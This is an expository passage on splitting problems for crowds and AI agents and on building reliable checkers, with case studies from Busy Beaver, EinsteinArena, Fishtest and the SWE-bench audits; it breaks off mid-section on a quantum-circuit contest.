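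Some of these machines run forever, even on a tape that starts with only 0s. The challenge was to find the most steps a five-state machine can take on such a tape before stopping. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps, which anyone can confirm by running it. Showing that this is the maximum required proving that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report how an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022 proved this.

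Each of the ten entries can be blank or contain one of 20 instructions, so there are 21^10 tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The collaboration considered far fewer by filling in entries only as needed. It started with an empty table and ran the machine. Whenever the machine reached a blank entry, the search branched into the different ways of filling it.

If a machine's first instruction is "write 0, move right, stay in the same state", it will read 0s forever and never use its nine other entries. A single case therefore covers all 21^9, or about 794 billion, ways to fill those entries. The list also leaves out duplicates that differ only in the names of their states, and some mirror images. These steps reduce the list to 181,385,789 machines.

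Contributors then wrote "deciders", programs that take in a machine and classify it as halting, never halting or undecided. No decider can work for every possible machine, as Turing's result on halting programs implies, but a single decider can handle millions that behave in similar ways. Since a decider only had to give one of three answers, contributors could use any programming language and did not have to understand one another's code. They shared more than 20 collections of deciders. A public database showed how many machines were still undecided.

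No decider could settle 13 of the machines, so each of these needed its own proof. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered this by running it one step at a time. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long in Coq, as Rocq was then called.

During the first two years, the organisers accepted a decider only if another contributor had independently reproduced it with matching results and somebody had written a proof that it was correct. In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a Coq proof of the whole result. It contained the deciders and also the program that lists the machines, which other participants had thought too slow to run inside a proof assistant. Including that program closed an important gap, because the final answer could have been wrong if the list had missed a machine, even if every decider was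 right about every machine it received.

In the earlier proof for four-state machines, from 1983, Allen Brady examined the last remaining machines by going through long printouts and reported that he was satisfied none would ever stop. Readers had to take this on trust. The Coq proof confirms his answer, and someone who trusts Coq now has to read only the 121 lines that state the theorem and define its terms.

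A single unsettled case can keep a project of this kind from reaching its goal. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote, about 1,214 of some 33 billion six-state machines were still undecided. One of them, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. That almost certainly never happens, but proving it looks extremely hard, and until somebody does, nobody will know the maximum for six states. An unsettled part did less harm in the other two projects. An open question in algebra leaves one gap in the results, and a Polymath8 group that got stuck could keep its last estimate.

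### Work that nobody can list in advance

In all three projects, the organisers could state the goal exactly before anyone began, whereas writers and programmers often find out what the parts of a task are only by doing it.

In 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues tried to split writing into microtasks with a system called CrowdForge. Its three steps, partition, map and reduce, come from a method for spreading a computation over many machines. For an encyclopaedia article, one worker writes an outline (partition), several workers collect facts for each heading (map), and other workers turn the facts under a heading into a paragraph (reduce). The researchers had workers on Mechanical Turk write articles about New York City in this way. On average, raters preferred these articles to ones that individual workers had written for similar pay, and rated them about as good as the Simple English Wikipedia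 article. In another experiment, workers compared cars for somebody who wanted to buy one.

This is good evidence that strangers can write a readable article in small pieces. But an article about a city is an easy case, because a paragraph on its transport can be right regardless of what is in the paragraph on its parks. In a novel, which is Benkler's example of work that is hard to split, a change in chapter two can ruin chapter twenty. The ratings also measured readers' opinions of the articles, so they do not show that a program could have checked the parts.

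LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues argue in *Microtask Programming* that a scheme like CrowdForge's does not work for software, because it passes every piece of work through a fixed series of steps. Nobody can foresee from a program's description that a particular function (a named piece of a program that other pieces can use) will fail a particular test and need fixing, since neither the function nor the test exists yet. Their system, CrowdCode, therefore creates new microtasks as the program changes.

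They illustrate this with an imaginary drawing program. Alice is writing a function that moves a shape, and decides that another function should check whether the shape is valid. She describes this function but leaves it for somebody else to write. Later, Charles finds that a test of the moving function fails because the validity function gives the wrong answer. He replaces that answer with the correct one in his test, which then passes, and the system creates a new test for the validity function. Frank takes on that test and finds that the function needs another piece of information. Once he adds it, every part of the program that uses the function has to change, and the system creates microtasks for those changes.

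In a trial, two small crowds completed 1,008 microtasks and produced 490 lines of code and 149 tests. New contributors submitted their first piece of work in under 15 minutes, but the crowds needed roughly two microtasks for every line of code. LaToza and colleagues wanted to make use of people who would otherwise contribute nothing because joining a software project can take days, and they did not promise efficiency. A person still had to make the first split by specifying the main functions and the data those functions would use, and the researchers did not try to divide up the overall design.

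Research can also be hard to split because everything may depend on one missing idea. Several Polymath projects began well but stalled when nobody could get past the obstacles to their first promising approaches. More people can try more approaches, but an organiser cannot assign someone the task of having the missing idea.

### Why parts that pass can fail together

Suppose the ruler club wants longer rulers and asks contributors for short ones that it can lay end to end. One contributor sends a ruler with marks at 0, 1 and 4, which measures 1, 3 and 4. Another sends one with marks at 0, 2 and 7, which measures 2, 5 and 7. Both are valid, and they have no distance in common. Joined, they have marks at 0, 1, 4, 6 and 11, and the distance 5 occurs twice, between 1 and 6 and between 6 and 11.

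The trouble comes from the distances that cross the join. Four of the ten distances do, and checking each short ruler separately misses all four. The problem gets worse as the rulers gain marks. If the club joined two rulers with 14 marks each, 169 of the 351 distances would cross the join.

Sometimes a part works only under a condition that nobody has written down. The sieve in Polymath8 had an error term that shrank very quickly as *k* grew. Everyone could ignore it while *k* was in the millions, but it became large enough to matter when other improvements brought *k* down to around 6,000. Pintz found a better way to handle that step, which made the error almost vanish and lowered *k* to about 5,000. The moving function in the drawing program had a similar hidden condition. It passed its test only with the validity function's correct answer filled in by hand, so the test showed that it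 would work if the validity function did.

Contributors can also solve a slightly different problem from the one the organiser needs solved. In the algebra project, some left out the words that tell Prover9 which part of a formula a variable belongs to. The program then proved a different statement, and the contributors briefly appeared to have settled the question about finite sets, which is still open.

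A program that combines correct parts can still make mistakes. For the algebra project, Lean checked 10,657 proofs and 586,925 refutations. Ordinary software outside Lean derived the remaining answers from these, because checking 22 million separate theorems in Lean would have taken too long. The software applied simple rules, so a serious error seems unlikely, but anyone who relies on the full table must trust both that software and Lean's kernel.

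When people do the checking, someone has to make sure the parts fit together. Emmanuel Kowalski, one of the mathematicians behind the improved Type III estimate, checked the whole Polymath8 paper line by line and recalculated every numerical constant. He found one minor mathematical mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more. Kowalski thought this was remarkably few, and warned that a similar paper could have serious problems if its authors worked on their sections very independently, without a leader as strong as Tao. This is one experienced participant's judgement, and he had no example of a failed project to support it, but the example of the joined rulers shows how such problems could arise.

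### Testing a split before opening it to strangers

An organiser can find many of these problems cheaply, before anyone else has spent time on the parts:

1. *Write down why the parts add up.* The argument should show that if every part passes its checker, the whole problem is solved. The ruler club could not have written one, because its plan ignored the distances across the join. If no such argument exists, contributors can still work on parts, but the organiser needs a checker for the assembled result and has to run it every time.
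2. *Count the cases in two ways.* The algebra project found 8,178,279 true implications and 13,855,357 false ones. Together they make 22,033,636, which is 4,694 × 4,694, the right total when each law is also paired with itself. A matching total doesn't prove that every answer is correct, but a wrong one shows that something is missing or counted twice.
3. *Run a miniature version from start to finish.* Only 46 of the algebra laws use the operation at most twice, which gives 2,070 questions. That is enough to try out the checker, the software that combines answers and the instructions for contributors. It helps if the small version has a known answer. The Coq proof for five-state machines also handles machines with two, three and four states, where mathematicians had already published the maximum.
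4. *Try to break the whole with parts that pass.* The organiser should look for the most awkward submissions that each checker would accept and then put them together. A few minutes with three-mark rulers would have been enough to sink the club's plan.
5. *Give neighbouring parts to two people who may not talk to each other.* If one of them has to ask what units the other is using, or what happens when a list is empty, the description of the parts is incomplete. If the questions never stop, the two parts probably belong together.
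6. *Work out what happens if one part is never finished.* If it only leaves a gap, the organiser can open the call and accept that some questions may stay unanswered. If it would block the final result, contributors should get something of value along the way, such as a decider that other people can reuse or a shorter list of open cases.

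## Building a checker that strangers cannot fool by accident

Each part of a split problem needs a checker that can handle whatever strangers send. Most of them mean no harm, but they will send empty lists, numbers with far too many digits, and correct solutions in a form that nobody expected. The checker may accept wrong work, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject correct work, which is a *false rejection*. Loosening a check to avoid false rejections usually makes false acceptances more common.

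The organisers of EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents work on open mathematical problems, have had to deal with both. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the site, which opened in March 2026. Each problem has a written description, a required format, a note on whether a high or low score is better, and a checker written in Python.

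One problem is the touching-spheres question from earlier, which mathematicians call the *kissing number* problem. The EinsteinArena version is set in 11 dimensions, where a point is a list of 11 numbers and distances follow the same formula as in three. For about 40 years the best known arrangement had 582 spheres. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, raised this to 592. AlphaEvolve then reached 593, and the task on EinsteinArena was to find an arrangement of 594.

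### Format and validity rules

A good format leaves nothing to interpret. For the sphere problem, a submission is a list of 594 points with 11 numbers each.

If contributors send programs, the format also has to identify which version they mean. Fishtest, the testing system for the chess program Stockfish, runs contributors' code on many volunteers' computers. *Creating my first test*, a guide for newcomers, tells them to run a standard exercise and note how many chess positions their version searches, for example 4,190,940. If a volunteer's computer gets a different number, it has the wrong program. Each data file for Stockfish's neural network has a name computed from its contents, so two different files are very unlikely to have the same name.

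Validity rules determine which submissions get a score. The sphere checker must count the spheres, because a single sphere overlaps with nothing and would otherwise get a perfect score. The organiser must also decide whether to reject or repair slightly faulty submissions. EinsteinArena often repairs them. It moves each sphere's centre to the correct distance from the origin, and in a problem about sets of whole numbers it deletes duplicates. This avoids rejecting submissions over trivial errors, but the scored solution may then differ from the one the contributor sent, so the organiser should publish the repaired version.

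### A score that shows progress

Either 594 spheres fit or they don't, and a plain "no" gives contributors little help. EinsteinArena therefore follows AlphaEvolve in adding up the overlaps. Every sphere has a radius of 1, so the outer centres are 2 away from the origin, and two outer spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between centres *i* and *j*, the overlap penalty is

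$$C = \sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; 2 - d_{ij})$$

A pair that just touches adds nothing, and neither does a pair at distance 2.3, but a pair at distance 1.9 adds 0.1. The sum covers 176,121 pairs, and only a valid arrangement scores exactly 0.

Typing this formula directly into Python may create a serious bug. A point whose coordinates are all 0 has no direction, so the checker cannot move it to distance 2 from the origin. Common numerical software returns NaN ("not a number") instead. If the program then computes `max(0, NaN)`, Python returns 0, so a contributor who accidentally sent 594 rows of zeros would get a perfect score. The checker has to reject all-zero rows before it calculates anything.

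### Isolated execution

EinsteinArena runs each check in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the system. Even a submission made only of numbers can use up a computer's memory, and one crash should not hold up everybody else. Isolation matters more when contributors send code, which may run forever or leave behind files that change the next person's result. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the sandbox, with limits on time and memory, though deliberate attacks need further defences. It also helps to record whether the submission failed or the checker broke, because a contributor deserves another run if the checker was at fault.

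### When sixteen digits are not enough

Computers usually store fractions in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. That is enough for most purposes, but good sphere arrangements contain thousands of pairs that touch exactly, and a tiny rounding error can make such a pair appear to overlap.

A calculator that keeps only four digits shows the problem. Suppose two centres are at (0, √2, √2) and (√2, 0, √2). Their exact distance is √(2 + 2) = 2, so the spheres touch. The calculator stores √2 as 1.414, squares it to get 1.999, and adds two of these to get 3.998. It rounds the square root to 1.999 and reports an overlap that doesn't exist. If another pair is 1.9998 apart, the calculator rounds the distance to 2.000 and misses a real overlap.

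Double precision makes both mistakes at a much smaller scale. Just below 2, neighbouring numbers in this format differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so an overlap of 10⁻²⁰ disappears. This became a practical problem on EinsteinArena in April 2026. The best penalty there had long been about 0.156, but on 8 April alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119, and other agents quickly reduced the remaining overlaps. Together AI, the company behind the site, reports in *EinsteinArena* (2026) that the organisers had to improve the checker overnight because standard arithmetic was no longer precise enough to judge the results. They eventually moved to 80 significant digits, which is enough to detect an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰.

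More digits only postpone the difficulty, since an overlap of 10⁻⁹⁰ would still vanish. For submissions made of whole numbers, EinsteinArena uses exact arithmetic instead. One way to do this relies on the *inner product* of two points, written *x*·*y*, which is what you get by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Two spheres don't overlap if the angle between their centres, seen from the origin, is at least 60 degrees. That is true exactly when *x*·*y* is zero or negative, or when

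$$4\,(x\cdot y)^2 \le (x\cdot x)(y\cdot y)$$

For (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), both sides equal 4, so the spheres touch. The calculation needs no square roots or rounding.

Exact checks also work for very large arrangements. The program behind *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) compared 296 billion pairs in dimension 39 alone and found that the smallest angle was exactly 60 degrees. But whole-number arithmetic can still go wrong when the numbers get too large. Some coordinates in dimension 38 had about 17 digits, and their products didn't fit in the usual 64-bit format, so the program used 128 bits.

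### From nearly valid to exact

The arrangement from alpha_omega_agents had 17,088 pairs of spheres that touched or slightly overlapped, about a tenth of all pairs. An agent called KawaiiCorgi found the penalty awkward to minimise and replaced it. For two centres at distance 2 from the origin, *d*² = 8 − 2(*c*ᵢ·*c*ⱼ), so the spheres touch exactly when the inner product is 2. The agent therefore minimised

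$$\sum_{i<j} (c_i\cdot c_j - 2)^2$$

Bianchi and colleagues write this as a sum over all pairs, but most pairs in a valid arrangement are too far apart to have an inner product of 2. So the agent presumably summed only over the pairs that should touch.

The next step was to make the problem linear. If two centres move by small amounts *u* and *v*, their inner product becomes

$$(c_i+u)\cdot(c_j+v) = c_i\cdot c_j + c_i\cdot v + c_j\cdot u + u\cdot v$$

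The last term is a product of two small quantities, and leaving it out turns each condition into a linear equation in the moves. There are 594 × 11 = 6,534 coordinates to adjust and 17,088 conditions to meet. LSQR, a method from 1982, handles systems of this size well. If the moves are around 10⁻¹⁰, the omitted term is around 10⁻²⁰, so repeating the step can shrink the error very quickly. The loss fell to about 10⁻⁵⁰. It started at 10⁻¹⁰ according to the paper, or 10⁻¹³ according to Together AI.

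KawaiiCorgi then found that most inner products were extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1, and rounded them. This was a guess that could have made some spheres overlap, but it was safe to try because an exact checker would detect any overlap. The penalty was 0, and the record rose to 594.

The organisers then had agents extend the result. They reached 600 fairly easily with the same method and found that all their arrangements of 594 to 600 points shared 496 points. Of these, 16 have a single coordinate of 2 or −2, and the other 480 have four coordinates of 1 or −1, with all remaining coordinates 0. An agent then reached 604 by keeping these 496 points and adding 108 new ones that involve √2.

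People can check the new points by hand. For a new point and an old one that don't touch, the largest inner product is 1 + 2√2/3, or about 1.94. They can confirm that this is below 2 without decimals, because the square of 2√2/3 is 8/9, which makes 2√2/3 less than 1.

By 11 April the record was 604, which *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) also reports in its history of the problem. The organisers directed the larger jump that followed 594, so the step to 594 is better evidence that strangers' agents can build on one another's work.

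### A public copy, a threshold and eleven records

Anyone can download EinsteinArena's checkers and run them on their own computers. Contributors can then find their own mistakes and submit only when they expect an improvement, which saves the organiser computing time.

Two copies of the same checker can still disagree slightly, because a computer rounds after every step and the order of the steps affects the result. In double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Two nearly equal solutions might therefore rank differently on different computers. EinsteinArena handles this with a *minimum-improvement threshold*, the margin by which a submission must beat the best score to take first place. The organisers set this margin separately for each problem. It should be larger than any rounding difference, but small enough that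 contributors still find it worthwhile to submit modest improvements.

Bianchi and colleagues claim 11 new records as of May 2026, and their gains vary enormously:

| Problem | Previous best | New best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem: prove a lower limit on how common primes are | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 8.0% |
| Flat polynomials: choose 70 signs that keep a polynomial small | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 4.5% |
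| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 604 | 1.9% |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | 1.4556 | 1.4523 | 0.23% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.9610 | 0.9626 | 0.17% |
| Edges and triangles in networks | −0.71249 | −0.71171 | 0.11% |
| Erdős minimum overlap | 0.380876 | 0.380871 | 0.0013% |
| Ratio of longest to shortest distance among 16 points | 12.889266 | 12.889230 | 0.0003% |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.5028629 | 1.5028609 | 0.0001% |
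| Spreading 50 points over a sphere | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 | 0.00004% |
| Packing 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 | 0.000005% |

A threshold of one part in a million would have blocked the last two. It would suit the overlap penalty even less, where going from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ is a big step towards an exact answer but barely changes the score.

One of the 11 records, the score on the prime number problem, may be a record only for AI, because the paper says people already had substantially better solutions than AI systems did. Another AI system has since improved the Erdős result to 0.380868. Together AI also counted 11 records in April, but its list included two packing and point-placing problems instead of the Erdős problem and the second autocorrelation inequality.

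### Scores that change from run to run

Chess programs present a different difficulty because luck affects every result. When someone proposes a change to Stockfish, Fishtest plays the new version against the old one, but most changes make so little difference that even thousands of games may not reveal it. If the developers always played a fixed number of games, they would waste many on obviously bad changes, but if they stopped as soon as the new version was ahead, they would accept some changes that had only been lucky.

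Fishtest uses a *sequential probability ratio test*, which works as follows:

1. The developers choose two possible values for the difference in strength, a lower bound and an upper bound.
2. As results come in, the program works out how probable they would be if the upper bound were true, divides by how probable they would be if the lower bound were true, and takes the logarithm. This is the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR.
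3. If the LLR reaches 2.94, the change passes. If it falls to −2.94, the change fails. Until then, the games continue.

The limit of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05. It keeps the chance of a wrong decision at about 5 per cent if the true difference equals one of the bounds.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the bounds are in "normalised Elo". Elo is the usual rating scale for chess, and the normalised version also takes account of how much results vary. A good approximation for the LLR is

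$$\text{LLR} \approx \frac{N\,(b_1-b_0)\left(m-\frac{b_0+b_1}{2}\right)}{347.4^2}$$

where *N* is the number of games, *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the bounds, *m* is the measured difference, and 347.4 comes from the definition of the scale.

In May 2026 a contributor proposed removing a limit from one of Stockfish's formulas. The bounds were −1.75 and 0.25, so the test checked whether the simpler code did noticeable harm. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026), the new version won 94,115 games, lost 94,250 and drew 176,403. It lost 135 more games than it won, so *m* is about −0.26. That is 0.49 above −0.75, the midpoint of the bounds. The LLR is therefore roughly 364,768 × 2 × 0.49 / 120,700 = 2.96, and the change passed.

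Another simplification, in August 2025, was tested against the same bounds and needed only 16,352 games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025) gives 4,336 wins, 4,090 losses and 7,926 draws, which makes *m* about 10.2. This is 22 times as far from the midpoint, and the test took about one twenty-second as many games. The two changes finished with almost the same LLR, 2.96 and 2.95, although one measured far better than the other. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, points out that the test only indicates which bound is closer to the truth.

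Changes usually have to pass one test with fast games and another with slower ones. If the two tests err independently, a change whose effect equals the lower bound passes both about once in 400 tries. But a change whose effect equals the upper bound passes both only about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a single test. Fishtest also looks for volunteers' computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest, since one faulty machine could spoil a test.

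### Correct work that a checker rejects

If the ruler club had checked submissions against a stored copy of the best ruler, it would have accepted 0, 1, 4, 9, 11 and rejected its mirror image, 0, 2, 7, 10, 11, which is just as good. The same mistake is common in software tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that measures how well AI models fix bugs in real programs. The model gets a description of the bug but doesn't see the tests used to check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4 per cent.

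In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered things the description left out. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three.

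The auditors picked problems that a model had struggled with, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. But they found 82 faulty problems, 16 per cent of the 500, so a solver who relied only on the descriptions could hardly score much above 84 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, since its own models are scored on them, but anyone can look up these two examples. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024, which shows how easily reviewers miss such faults.

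OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the set's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. The estimates differ partly because the reviewers were not all looking for the same faults, but even the lowest means that about one task in seven is unfair.

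The tests in both sets came from real software projects, where programmers had written each one to check a particular repair. An organiser who reuses such tests should remove any that depend on how a solution works internally and make sure the problem description specifies everything the remaining tests check.

### Wrong work that a checker accepts

Organisers often allow a small tolerance so that rounding errors don't cause false rejections. In the 12-dimensional sphere problem, researchers have a valid arrangement of 841 spheres. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) also reports an attempt with 842 that narrowly fails. On the paper's scale, the inner product of two points may be at most 0.5, and the largest in this attempt is about 0.5009. A checker with a tolerance of 0.001 would have accepted it as a new record. It is safer to use a tolerance only for showing progress and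 to require an exact check before accepting a record.

Some conditions apply to infinitely many points, and a program that tests a sample may miss a violation. EinsteinArena checks the flat polynomials at a million points on a circle and takes the highest value, so it could miss a higher peak between two points. A theorem called Bernstein's inequality limits how fast a polynomial can change. For degree 69 and this many points, a missed peak could be at most about 0.02 per cent higher than the value found. This error is too small to explain the record's 4.5 per cent improvement.

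The check for the prime number problem is weaker. A submission must satisfy a condition for every number from 1 upwards, but the checker tries only 10 million random numbers up to ten times the largest one in the submission's list. If the condition fails on one ten-millionth of that range, the checker will miss the failure about 37 per cent of the time, and it tests nothing beyond the range. A high score is therefore good evidence, but a new bound needs a separate proof that the condition always holds.

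Incomplete tests cause the same error in software. The human engineers who examined SWE-bench Pro judged incomplete tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all its tasks, while the agents who reviewed it put the figure at 4.1 per cent.

In other cases, a program checks all the data it is given, but the result also depends on an argument the program doesn't check. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) splits each of its results into a finite set of data that a program checks and a mathematical argument that the data is sufficient. A mistake in the argument would invalidate the result even if the data passed, so somebody has to review the argument.

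False acceptance is particularly harmful under the best-so-far rule. If the organiser had accepted the faulty arrangement of 842 spheres, a contributor who later found a valid arrangement of 842 would not have beaten the record. Others might also have spent weeks building on the faulty arrangement.

### Trying out a checker before launch

An afternoon of deliberately awkward submissions will usually reveal the worst faults:

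1. *Send several correct solutions.* They should include the current record and solutions from people who worked separately and saw only the description. If the checker rejects one, its rules are probably too narrow.
2. *Send rubbish.* Try an empty list, one item, all zeros, duplicates, NaN, text in place of numbers, and numbers with a thousand digits. None of these should get a good score or stop the next check from running.
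3. *Spoil a correct solution very slightly.* Move one sphere by 0.001, then by a millionth, and so on until the checker no longer detects the overlap. The organiser then knows how small an error can slip through.
4. *Test the exact limit.* Spheres that just touch should pass.
5. *Run the same submission many times on different computers.* The minimum-improvement threshold should be larger than any difference between the scores.
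6. *Trace every test to a sentence in the description.* If there is no such sentence, either add one or drop the test.
7. *For a noisy score, submit changes that are known to be bad.* With a 5 per cent error limit, about five in a hundred changes at the lower bound should pass. If 20 do, something is wrong with the test.
8. *Let a few outsiders try it and read every rejection.* OpenAI found its faulty tests by looking closely at problems that a capable model kept failing.
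9. *Plan for repairs.* Give each version of the checker a number, keep all submissions and score them again after every change. EinsteinArena does not store rejected submissions, so its organisers cannot restore one that an earlier version turned away by mistake unless the contributor sends it again.

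## Running the competition and keeping the best result

Once the checker works, the organiser can open the competition. Only the best attempt counts under the best-so-far rule, and that affects how many people to invite, how different their attempts should be, and when to let them see one another's solutions.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose attempts at a problem score 50 points on average, where higher is better. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. The best of 10 independent attempts then scores about 65 on average, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 scores about 75 (2.5 standard deviations above), and the best of 1,000 about 82 (3.2 above). Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, but the best score keeps rising, and a program checks the extra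 attempts so that people don't have to.

When an organiser keeps only the best result, variety among contributors can matter more than their average quality. If 100 cautious contributors average 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, their best attempt will score about 63. If 100 bold ones average only 40 with a standard deviation of 15, their best will score about 78. The organiser should therefore invite the bold group, even though someone who had to hire one person at random should choose from the cautious group.

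All this assumes that the attempts are independent. When contributors copy one another, their scores rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between any two attempts, μ the average, σ the standard deviation and *m*ₙ the number of standard deviations for *n* independent attempts (1.5, 2.5 or 3.2 above), then in a simple model where all attempts share one common component

$$\text{expected best} = \mu + \sigma\, m_n \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

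With a correlation of 0.75 the square root is one half, so copying removes half of the gain:

| Attempts | Expected best, independent | Expected best, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 58 |
| 100 | 75 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 66 |

A hundred contributors who follow one another this closely are worth about six who work alone. The same may be true of a hundred people who run the same AI model with similar instructions, even if they never look at the public record.

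The formula leaves out the main benefit of copying, which is that people can start from the best solution so far. Suppose the 1,000 attempts come in ten rounds of 100, and everyone in a round changes the current record. If changes lower the score by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 changes will raise it by about 7.5. Ten rounds then gain about 75 points, while the best of 1,000 independent attempts beats the average by only 32. But if changes lower the score by 15 points on average, about seven rounds in eight will produce no improvement. These numbers are invented, but they show that copying works better when small changes to the record often improve it, and that fresh attempts are better when there is little room to improve the record.

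### Publishing during the contest or at the end

The organiser therefore has to decide when contributors may see one another's solutions. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) distinguishes intermediate disclosure, where solutions become public during the work, from final disclosure, where they become public only at the end. Intermediate disclosure lets others reuse a good idea, but it also reduces the reward for having one, since a rival can copy it and win. The Human Genome Project got around this by guaranteeing stable funding to more than a thousand scientists, who agreed in return to release gene sequences within 24 hours of discovery.

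Boudreau and Lakhani tested the two rules in a field experiment on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. Over two weeks, 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists worked on an algorithm for a problem in computational biology. According to Joho the Blog's notes on a talk by Lakhani, *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014), the researchers matched participants on skill before randomly assigning them to groups, and a program scored the submissions. In the intermediate groups, everyone could inspect and reuse each solution as soon as it was submitted. In the final-disclosure groups, solutions stayed hidden until the two weeks ended. Participants competed for prizes only within their own group, and the prize pool was $18,000.

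Hiding solutions attracted more people and more effort, and contributors tried a wider range of approaches. But Innovation Growth Lab, a group that collects trials of innovation policy, notes in its summary that much of that effort went into weaker approaches. When solutions were public, contributors tried fewer approaches, and according to Innovation Growth Lab's record of the trial, scores rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the maximum. Making solutions public produced better solutions at lower cost.

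Boudreau and Lakhani rightly warn against generalising that last result. They needed unusually large groups to imitate a whole population of inventors, which left them with very few groups to compare. Members of an open group also copy one another, so their scores are not independent. If one early contributor happened to publish an excellent solution, the whole group would look good. The trade-off between more reuse and more effort and variety is better supported, because it showed up in what people did as well as in their final scores.

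Innovation Growth Lab infers from the experiment that publishing early is likely to help when an effective solution already exists, and that waiting may work better when nobody has one yet. One experiment on one problem cannot establish this, but the invented rounds above suggest why it is plausible. A known good solution can usually be improved in small steps, while finding the first workable one may require trying something unusual.

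### Contests where anyone could take the leader's code

MathWorks, which sells the numerical programming language MATLAB, tried the open rule in week-long contests that it ran twice a year from 1999 to 2012, according to its *Coding in a Petri Dish*. Contributors received a hard optimisation problem, similar to finding the shortest route through many cities, and submitted a program that solved it. The server ran each program on a hidden set of tests and gave it a score that combined the quality of its answers with its running time. It then posted the score and the full code on the leaderboard, where anyone could copy the code.

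In the MathWorks contests, somebody could take the leading program, change a single line to make it slightly faster, and become the new leader. MathWorks says contestants found this both irritating and very motivating. Ned Gulley, who worked on the contests at the company, begins *In Praise of Tweaking* by asking why anyone would share an idea with a rival who can use it to win. Nobody could enter without sharing, so a contestant who held back an idea also gave up the chance to lead with it.

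The 2010 contest "Sailing Home" asked for a program to steer a boat to an island and back, using the wind as much as possible and the motor as little as possible. The score depended on how close the boat came to the island, how far from home it finished, how much fuel it used, how long the program ran and how complicated the code was. In *Matlab Contest Builds On The Best*, the winner, André Fioravanti, a doctoral student based in France, said that the score improved remarkably fast once cooperation started and that most of the competitors were doing exactly the same thing.

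MathWorks likewise reports that the algorithms improved "with shocking speed", though the code was not always pretty. This is weaker evidence than the TopCoder experiment, because the company was promoting its own contest and had no closed contest on the same problem to compare it with. The contests do show that people will keep competing for years under a rule that lets others take their work. Their enthusiasm could also strain the system. In one contest, a single contributor entered more than 200 times in a week, and the server still had about 180 entries to process when the deadline passed.

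By 2010 the contests had a phase called "darkness", which apparently kept code hidden. Chalker (2010), a contestant, reported just after one contest opened that he could see his entry's code "even though we are in darkness". A hidden start followed by an open phase is a sensible compromise for many organisers. Contestants work independently for the first few days, and afterwards everyone can improve the best attempts. Contributors need to know the schedule in advance, because anyone who expects their code to stay hidden may feel cheated when it appears.

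### ECDSA.Fail's task and its three checks

The quantum-circuit project ECDSA.Fail, which Eigen Labs launched on 30 May 2026, published accepted solutions from the start. It concerned the mathematics that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts. An account's private key is a secret number *k*. A computer calculates the public key by adding a fixed point on a certain curve to itself *k* times, using a rule that combines two points of the curve into a third. Working backwards from the public key to *k* would take ordinary computers about 2^128 steps, too many to be practical. A large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, and most of its work would be adding points on the curve.

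Contributors had to design a circuit for one such addition. It receives a point in 512 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and replaces it with the sum of that point and another known one. The score was

$$S = Q \times T$$

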